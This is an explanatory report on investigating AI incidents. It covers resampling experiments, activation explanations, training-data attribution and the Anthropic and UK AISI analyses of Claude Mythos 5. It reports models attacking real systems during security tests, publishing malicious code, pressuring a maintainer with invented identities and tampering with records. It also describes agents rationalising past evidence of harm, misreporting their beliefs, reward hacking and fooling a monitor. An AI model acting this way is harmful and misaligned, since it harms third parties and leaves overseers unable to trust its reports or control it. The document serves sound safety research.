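A system's account of its own failure can still be useful to investigators. The Replit agent correctly reported that it had deleted the database but wrongly said that nobody could restore it. Both statements were easy to check, by looking at the database and trying to restore it. An account is most useful when it leads investigators to something they didn't know about and can confirm without the system's help.

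The Hugging Face investigators made several such checks. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. An earlier version of this check showed that their first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, which led OpenAI to supply a fuller set. The investigators also had to estimate the time of each action from clues in the transcripts. They compared a sample of 20 estimates with exact times from OpenAI, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

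Checking an AI system's account against a second record is only as reliable as that record. Some agents had tried to delete or edit messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but agents later gained control of computers that ran the board, before OpenAI copied its contents. The best record for comparison is one that the agents never had permission to change or an opportunity to break into.

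Police take a similar approach with human witnesses. Detectives try to get an account before revealing what they know, then look for independent support, because a sincere witness can be mistaken and a leading question can add a detail to someone's memory. Leading questions are a greater danger with a model, because whatever investigators type becomes part of the text from which it produces its answer. But investigators can put each question to a fresh copy of the model.

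The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even when a chain of thought and an independent record agree. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived, and carried on. The message plausibly contributed to that decision, but the agent might have resumed anyway. To find out, investigators would have to run the model again from the same point without the message.

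## Can experiments on the model make up for missing evidence?

Experiments on a model can show what changes its behaviour, which is seldom clear from a transcript alone. They provide weaker evidence of what happened inside the model during a particular run, and weaker still of which part of its training was responsible. In the main experiment, called resampling, investigators rerun the model from some point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence, and see whether it acts differently.

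The most detailed example is an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released products have, which is normal for such tests. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests. (In a separate UK AI Security Institute case, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the model had internet access on purpose.)

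### A diagnosis that changed

In July, Anthropic had already judged three of the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. This judgment is close to calling the incidents a data fault, since the models acted on a false statement in their instructions.

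The evidence for this came mostly from the models' chains of thought. Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public registry, kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. An internal research model wrote much the same while breaking into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

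In September, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour. It found that they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm (recklessness). It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic still calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause, and sealing off the tests would have prevented all four incidents. A model that stopped as soon as it had good evidence that a target was real would probably have prevented them too. Both repairs pass the counterfactual test, but only the change to the model also helps when a different barrier fails.

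An automated monitor was misled as easily as the July investigators were. When Anthropic later ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because it relied on the model's written claim that nothing real was at stake. After Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Asking the model about the evidence

There are at least three explanations for why Mythos 5 carried on. It may have believed its instructions, it may not have cared whether the systems were real, or it may have known they were real and concealed this.

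Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence that the system was real. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the output as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't raise the question.

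So the model was able to recognize the clues. The comparison probably overstates the bias, though, because the copies were asked a direct question and had not been told that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that instruction has some reason to treat each clue as a sign of a very good replica. But that reason weakens over a long run because, as Anthropic points out, the plan soon required steps that an exercise was unlikely to include, such as looking for cryptocurrency.

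Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript into a summary for the second time. The systems were real throughout, so the answers must have depended heavily on what else the model was reading. This counts against the explanation that the model was honestly mistaken from beginning to end.

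The evidence of concealment is weaker. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time. These answers contradict each other, so some can't be honest reports of a belief, but Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

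Follow-up questions can also produce the answer that the investigator expects. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to access the company's system. Anthropic then asked who had granted it, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The model conceded every time that it had no permission. These questions practically supply the answer, so the concession shows that the model could reach the right conclusion when led to it, but not that it knew this during the attack.

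### Editing the evidence

Resampling avoids some of this trouble because it measures what the model does. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about whether the target was real, better evidence should have stopped it. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and edited the preceding output to look more realistic, for example by adding genuine-looking certificate details. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. In one run it wrote that this looked like the real thing or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

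That badly weakens the honest-mistake explanation, but complete indifference does not fit the evidence either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, no run continued by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have assumed it was allowed to continue unless it was certain that the host was on the public internet.

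Another experiment tested whether the model carried on mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came right before the model acted, the model stopped in 90% of runs. That fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect may also explain how an instruction at the top of a very long transcript loses its effect.

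The results for Opus 4.7 are easier to interpret. This model had already written that its target was real, so the rival explanations were that it didn't care about doing harm or that it thought it had permission. Anthropic edited the transcript in three ways and counted how often the model acted against the company.

| Version of the transcript | Any action against the company | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
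|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69% | 21% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system denying permission | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. If each version was run 48 times, which would fit the published percentages, the first two rows differ by a single run. The notice denying permission cut the rate by two-thirds, and the remaining behaviour was nearly all reading. An unchecked assumption of permission therefore explains the behaviour better than indifference to harm does. In reruns of the original transcript, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

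These experiments have limits too. Anthropic could hardly give the model internet access again, so in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Language models also graded most of the results, and nobody could check them all by hand. But a grader that is too strict or too lenient should distort every row of the table in roughly the same way, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the rates themselves.

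Even so, Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is strange after July. Experience in reading a model's explanation doesn't help much if the explanation is wrong, and it was resampling that exposed the difference between what Mythos 5 said and what it did.

### A steady tendency or a chance error?

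In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the behaviour of the internal research model, the newest of the three. Late in its run, the model had recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. But a transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

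The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same considerations kept it going each time, its chance of stopping within 100 actions could stay close to 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Repeated runs are the obvious way to separate a steady disposition from bad luck, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the idea a mathematical form. They put the same task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

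error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, ranges from 0 for a model that always fails the same way to 1 for a model whose failures follow no pattern. Averaging many answers to a question reduces the variance but does not change the bias. If a wrong answer disappears when investigators average 30 runs, it was therefore mostly due to chance.

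Anthropic's rebuilt version of the security exercise gives a simple example. Score a run 1 if the model does something severely harmful and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If a model does harm in a share *p* of its runs, then

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and variance accounts for 1 − *p* of the error. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, so only 18% of its error counts as chance. For its successor, Mythos 5.1, the rate was 33%, and 67% of the error counts as chance.

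Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though this second trend was very noisy. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

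Critics accept the pattern more readily than the conclusion. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the measure is only a fraction, so it can be high for a model that hardly ever fails, and that a broken program that always prints the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that a model can be biased because it lacks ability, not because it has the wrong objective. One reply defending the paper concedes that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, argues that the link with task length is extremely robust and that a model's hidden goal would show up as bias.

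*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that link. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the link could come from the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, but that comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

The main danger for someone investigating an incident is reading "variance" as "no cause". Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a minority of runs, but only when it had concluded that its surroundings were fake. Those failures share a condition that engineers could work on, even though two-thirds of the error counts as variance. The research model shows this more clearly. It stopped in 100% of runs when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in none when the statement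 said that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the model had some effect, but far too little to explain the difference. The model's judgement of its situation varied from run to run, but its behaviour was quite predictable once that judgement was settled.

The method also needs a correct answer to measure against. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) argues that the method can't detect a system whose outputs stay consistent while drifting from reality. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by dividing bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. The health-cost algorithm had the second kind of bias, so scoring repeated runs against recorded costs would not have exposed it.

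Thirty runs may also be too few for an investigation. If a behaviour occurs in 5.5% of runs, there is about an 18% chance that it won't appear in any of the 30. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, investigators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Reading the model's activations

If a model's words can't settle what it believed, investigators can try to look inside it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's main tool for interpreting these is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a paragraph of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. Training the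 pair reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. Nothing in this formula requires the paragraph to be true. It only has to help the second copy recover the numbers.

The tool can still produce good leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's paragraphs kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, so researchers suspected a particular kind of faulty training example. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor usually failed even with the tool, but it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less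 than 3% without it.

The tool gave hints that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in such reasoning, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

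That caution is justified, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder makes false claims about the text a model has read at a substantial rate, though it gets broad themes right more often than details. Investigators can check those claims against the transcript, but they have no way to verify what the model believed. To interpret the 19%, they would need to know how often the tool reports that something is real when the model has no such belief.

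Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, see a problem with the whole design because a text can contain enough information to pick out the right activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. More training may not solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training the texts became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues propose a different training signal that slows the growth of unsupported details.

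Some of the texts about Mythos 5 described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated at that moment, and the tool may only have described that argument. In the research model, Anthropic found signs of rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on, and no reliable sign in answers where it stopped. But the model had said it wouldn't proceed in only 225 answers altogether. If the comparison rests on the other 15, a signal this rare would be missing from all of them about half the time, even if it were equally common there.

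### Looking for the cause in training

Even a perfect account of the run would not explain why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic looked for the origin in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and found no single root cause.

One hypothesis was that training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, which should then have become more common as training went on. Anthropic found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late, which weakens the hypothesis. Training could still be the cause, because a habit the model learned from other rewards could appear in a new setting.

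A more specific suspicion concerns training tasks on mock websites where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In some of these, Mythos 5 correctly recognized that it was in a simulation and guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning that this was acceptable there. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of its training, but Mythos 5 behaved this way more often than most other recent models. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one when in doubt.

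The third candidate was a set of tasks missing from training. Anthropic had built a few alignment tasks that were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, found little difference between them in tests, and released the version without them because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

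The evidence comes from a later experiment in which Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, continued its training with a wider range of alignment tasks, and compared the result with the finished model. Another model scored both for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Half-trained | about 5.2 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | about 4.1 |
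| Version with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 |

The extra alignment tasks appear to work. They added 1.3 points of the 2.4-point improvement, and the other 1.1 came without them. But a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, as glasses do for short sight. The tasks may have offset what the model learned on the mock websites, from rewards for cheating elsewhere, or from the human writing it was first trained on. Each of these would produce the same drop in the score.

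Anthropic's other results give a further reason for doubt. Older models such as Opus 4.7 averaged about 4.5 or more for biased reasoning, slightly worse than Mythos 5. Yet in the rebuilt security exercise, Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22% of runs and Mythos 5 did so in 82%. The biased-reasoning score therefore doesn't capture well whatever made Mythos 5 so much worse in that exercise.

Investigators can also add a suspected cause. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that Mythos 5 acquired its own behaviour that way.

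To run the counterfactual test itself, investigators have to find the suspected material in the original training, remove it, train the model again, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution means trying to work out which of a model's training examples produced a given behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives an unusually complete demonstration with OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data. The model had a fault that nobody had planted. It refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

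The final stage of OLMo 2's training used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model from before this stage with the model after it. Write *a*(*p*, *r*) for the earlier model's average activation as it reads prompt *p* followed by response *r*. They calculated two differences:

- Change in behaviour: *v* = *a*(*p*, new response) − *a*(*p*, old response)
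- Push from a training pair: *u* = *a*(*p*, better answer) − *a*(*p*, worse answer)

They averaged *v* over 150 prompts that showed the fault, then ranked every training pair by how closely the direction of its *u* matched that of the average. Some of the pairs they found this way were mislabeled because an automated grader had preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

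Xiao and Aranguri then modified the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. Removing the pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. The 63% is better evidence that the pairs caused the harmful responses, because swapping the labels also trains the model to behave well, which may account for part of the 78%. More than a third of the harmful responses remained after removal, so the fault had other sources or the ranking missed some of the examples.

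Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, but its success depended on having the complete data, the earlier version of the model and the means to retrain it. Most outside investigators have none of these.

Attribution looks much less reliable for reinforcement learning, where Anthropic was searching. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model by rewarding it for answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded attempts and retraining had reduced the behaviour in all three training runs, while removing an equal number of random attempts had no effect. The rewarded attempts were therefore a real cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should have identified them.

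Standard methods seemed to find the training steps responsible, at more than four times the rate of chance. But so did a control that ranked steps only by how much they had changed the model, without any information about the behaviour. The methods had found when the model was learning, but not which attempts had taught it the nonsense word. When used to pick out individual examples, they gave results that varied between training runs. Even for a single trained model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, when Nautiyal generated a new set of answers. The test covered only one small model and one artificial behaviour, but methods that couldn't reliably identify a known cause deserve little trust in cases where the cause is unknown.

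The choice of method also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted training examples with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations, and found that the best way of specifying the behaviour for one kind of corruption was not the best for the other. Investigators may therefore need a fair idea of the fault before they can find it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and publish the one that supports the claim they want. A company under investigation would have an obvious reason to do this.

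Retraining is the best protection against both problems, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions this way. A model the size of Mythos 5 would need far more, and only Anthropic could run the test. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the flawed mock-website tasks, but it has not reported training a version of Mythos 5 without them.

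## Do separate investigators of the same failure agree?

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they tested, and AISI's diagnosis is very close to the one Anthropic gave in September for similar incidents. They agree less on why newer models behave better. The two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

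### What AISI blamed in August

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the person who maintains the project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

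The two organisations' counts match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). The other affected run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These ten failures weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI named four causes:

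- The agent kept looking for ways to finish the task, including ways that meant deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the permitted scope.
- The agent had open internet access, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

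Open internet access clearly passes the counterfactual test, since all 19 actions took place on the live internet. The misconfigured prompt doesn't pass it for the incident as a whole, because AISI reports that the agent also went wrong in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The prompt could still have contributed a lot. If, for example, 20 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had the bad prompt and six of those went wrong, against three of the other 23, the failure rate would be 30% with the bad prompt and 13% without it. AISI's August summary doesn't give the real breakdown, which would help more in weighing this cause than anything the summary does include.

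### Two analyses in October

Anthropic examined all nine runs, the most serious one in depth, and asked what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend. AISI concentrated on the most serious run and asked narrower questions: when the model wrongly described the maintainer as simulated, how those statements related to its decision to attack, and whether they were reasonable given what it had seen (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

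When Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, they had software condense the transcript into a summary for the model to continue from. They then made up to 16 edits to the summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate edits, they wrote that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that it was not among the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. Finally, they either let the model continue while a second model simulated the results of its actions, or stopped and asked it about the maintainer.

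After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very probably at least 89%. "Continued" includes preparing for an attack as well as carrying one out. Even the version with none of the 16 edits differed slightly from the real run, because the original summary had called the maintainer a "persona" and the researchers corrected this in every version.

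Anthropic also replayed the run. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This doesn't conflict with AISI's 100%, because Anthropic counted how often the model started the attack, while AISI counted how often it continued one already under way.

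AISI also produced a third figure by writing 100 similar simulated security challenges and counting how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
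| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The attack rate for Mythos 5 is 60%, 83% or 100%, depending on where the run starts and what counts as an attack, but it is the highest in both organisations' comparisons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

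### Why newer models did better

The two organisations differ most clearly on the newer Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's position is more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

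Test awareness alone could explain Mythos 5.1's 0.3% attack rate only if the model suspected a test in about 99.5% of runs. This rough estimate assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test and is otherwise no better than Mythos 5, so that it attacks in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If its written reasoning mentions a test in far fewer than 99.5% of runs, either training made a real difference or the model often has suspicions that it doesn't write down. AISI can check its transcripts to see how often the reasoning mentions a test. Unwritten suspicions are harder to check for, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning.

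### Does it help to tell the model that its target is real?

AISI's and Anthropic's experiments seem to contradict each other on this question. AISI told Mythos 5 in many ways that the maintainer was real, and the attack rate did not change. In its September experiments on other incidents, Anthropic found that an internal research model always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real.

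These experiments changed different things. Let *q* be the probability that a model treats its target as real while it is working, and let *A*₁ and *A*₀ be its attack rates when it does and when it doesn't. Then

P(attack) = *qA*₁ + (1 − *q*)*A*₀

Writing the statement into the model's own reasoning pushes *q* close to 1, so the experiment measures *A*₁. Editing a summary only gives the model a reason to raise *q*, and *q* can stay low if the model explains that reason away, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, AISI asked about the maintainer after every turn, and the model's answers described the maintainer as simulated more and more often, though little it had learned justified this. Another model, judging only the tool results, rated them as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, neutral in six, and evidence for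 a link in one.

A second discrepancy is harder to explain because it involves the same model and nearly the same sentence. In September, Anthropic inserted a line stating that a host was on the public internet, and Mythos 5 never continued by its original route. One of AISI's edits also stated that the model was on the live public internet, but the model still attacked. The most likely reason is that the model justified its actions differently in the two incidents. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions had said there was no internet access, so the inserted line removed the model's main reason for thinking that nothing was real. In AISI's test, the internet access was deliberate, and the model often argued that the exercise's designers had planted the maintainer on a real website. Reminding the model that the website was real didn't contradict that argument.

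The position of the sentence may matter too, since Anthropic put it in the latest tool output and AISI put it in a long summary whose list of next steps still included the attack. Another edit stated that this route couldn't reach the protected data, yet the model continued. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. A model that simply follows the plan in front of it would behave similarly, and Anthropic's "momentum effect" from September is closer to that description. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same sentence in the summary, in the latest tool output and at the start of the reasoning, each with and without the list of next steps.

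AISI and Anthropic both found in experiments that a direct order works better than information. When AISI added a section telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 edits, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. AISI fairly presents those three attacks as a warning, but the other 22 runs support its August view that the missing prohibition was a cause. Anthropic had found the same pattern in Opus 4.7, which ignored better evidence that a company was real but stopped when the operator forbade access. Because the models and incidents were different, this seems to be the best-supported point of agreement between the two organisations.

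Even within one team, a result can depend on how a question is worded. When AISI asked models whether continuing would harm a real person, six of seven often attacked in situations where they answered yes. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour. Two organisations that chose different questions could easily have published opposite findings about the other three of those six models.

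### How independent were they?

Kumari calls the October publications a joint review, while AISI (2026) states that Anthropic performed its analysis independently. The two analyses were partly independent. A few researchers on each side read the same unredacted transcripts, and the teams exchanged findings as they worked. For its simulations, AISI used its own version of Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, and had Anthropic's Opus 5 run them and grade the results. If Opus 5 misreads a certain kind of reasoning, the error would affect all of AISI's figures, including those for Opus 5 itself. AISI's report also cites Anthropic's diagnosis of "biased reasoning", which Anthropic had published six weeks earlier.

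Suppose a team names a certain cause 80% of the time when it is the true one and 20% of the time when it isn't. If two teams work separately and both name it, that is 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely if they are right, which raises a 50% starting probability to 94%. If the second team always follows the first, its agreement adds nothing and the probability is 80%. If it follows the first half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the ratio is

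[0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)] ÷ [0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)] = 6

and the probability is 86%. Nobody knows where AISI and Anthropic fall on this scale, but 94% would be too generous.

Their choice of subject limits the agreement further. AISI's October report sets out to study only alignment failures. Its edits all concern the maintainer and the attack, not the misconfigured prompt, so it couldn't have found that the prompt was mainly responsible.

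AISI and Anthropic have partly opposing interests, which helps in weighing their findings. AISI designed the test, and Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why it was running internet-connected agents without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. A finding against the model takes some attention off AISI's controls. Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes as "IPO-bound", would gain from a finding against the test. Yet AISI blamed its own settings in August, and Anthropic blamed its own models in September for the earlier incidents. Those admissions deserve more weight than anything either organisation concludes about the other.

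AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, since it gets access to their models through voluntary agreements. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* suggests that this access isn't guaranteed. AISI had the model by its October report, which includes 300 runs of it and is critical of Anthropic. Still, an investigator that may lose access to the next model has a reason to word its findings cautiously.

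### How often doctors agree

Medicine has measured agreement between investigators over many cases. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when most answers are "no", because two reviewers who each answer "yes" on a random 10% of cases will agree on 82% of them.

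Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, had doctors review about 30,000 records from hospitals in New York State. When a second team reviewed a sample of the same records, the two teams agreed fairly well on whether medical care had injured the patient (kappa 0.61) but poorly on whether the care had been negligent (kappa 0.24). If each team found negligence in 10% of cases, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 86% of cases, compared with 82% by chance.

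Investigators also often disagree about whether a failure could have been prevented. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer asked 14 trained doctors to review 111 deaths and judge whether better care could have prevented them. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

People who investigate AI failures have no comparable figure. AISI and Anthropic examined one incident together, and calculating a kappa requires many incidents that two teams have classified separately. Even a high kappa would not show that the investigators were right, since two teams with the same training can make the same mistake.

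METR, which neither built the model nor ran the test, will give the next opinion on the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues say that AISI is giving it the transcripts for an independent review. METR already has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's earlier incidents, and Anthropic says that agreement allows its employees to share confidential information. METR's reviewers will read the same transcripts as the first two teams, after both have published their conclusions, which could influence the review. They could reduce this risk a little by having some analysts classify the nine Mythos 5 runs without seeing either report.

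## How often is the named cause right when the true cause is known?

Accuracy depends heavily on the test. The best software for tracing failures in AI agents identifies the exact step that went wrong in about a third to a half of cases. Automated auditors searching for a planted fault succeed about 22% of the time on the hardest group of models and, with the best tool, 87% of the time on the easiest group. Human auditors judged all five models correctly in one exercise and only one of five in another.

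Researchers can measure accuracy only where they have ground truth, meaning they know the real cause independently of the investigation. Real incidents rarely provide it, so researchers create it in one of two ways. They can plant a fault and see whether people who don't know about it can find it, much as the FBI tested fingerprint examiners on prints whose source it knew. The cause is then certain, but the planted fault may not resemble a natural one. Researchers can also have experts study natural failed runs in detail and label the cause, though these labels are only expert opinion.

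### Searching for a planted objective

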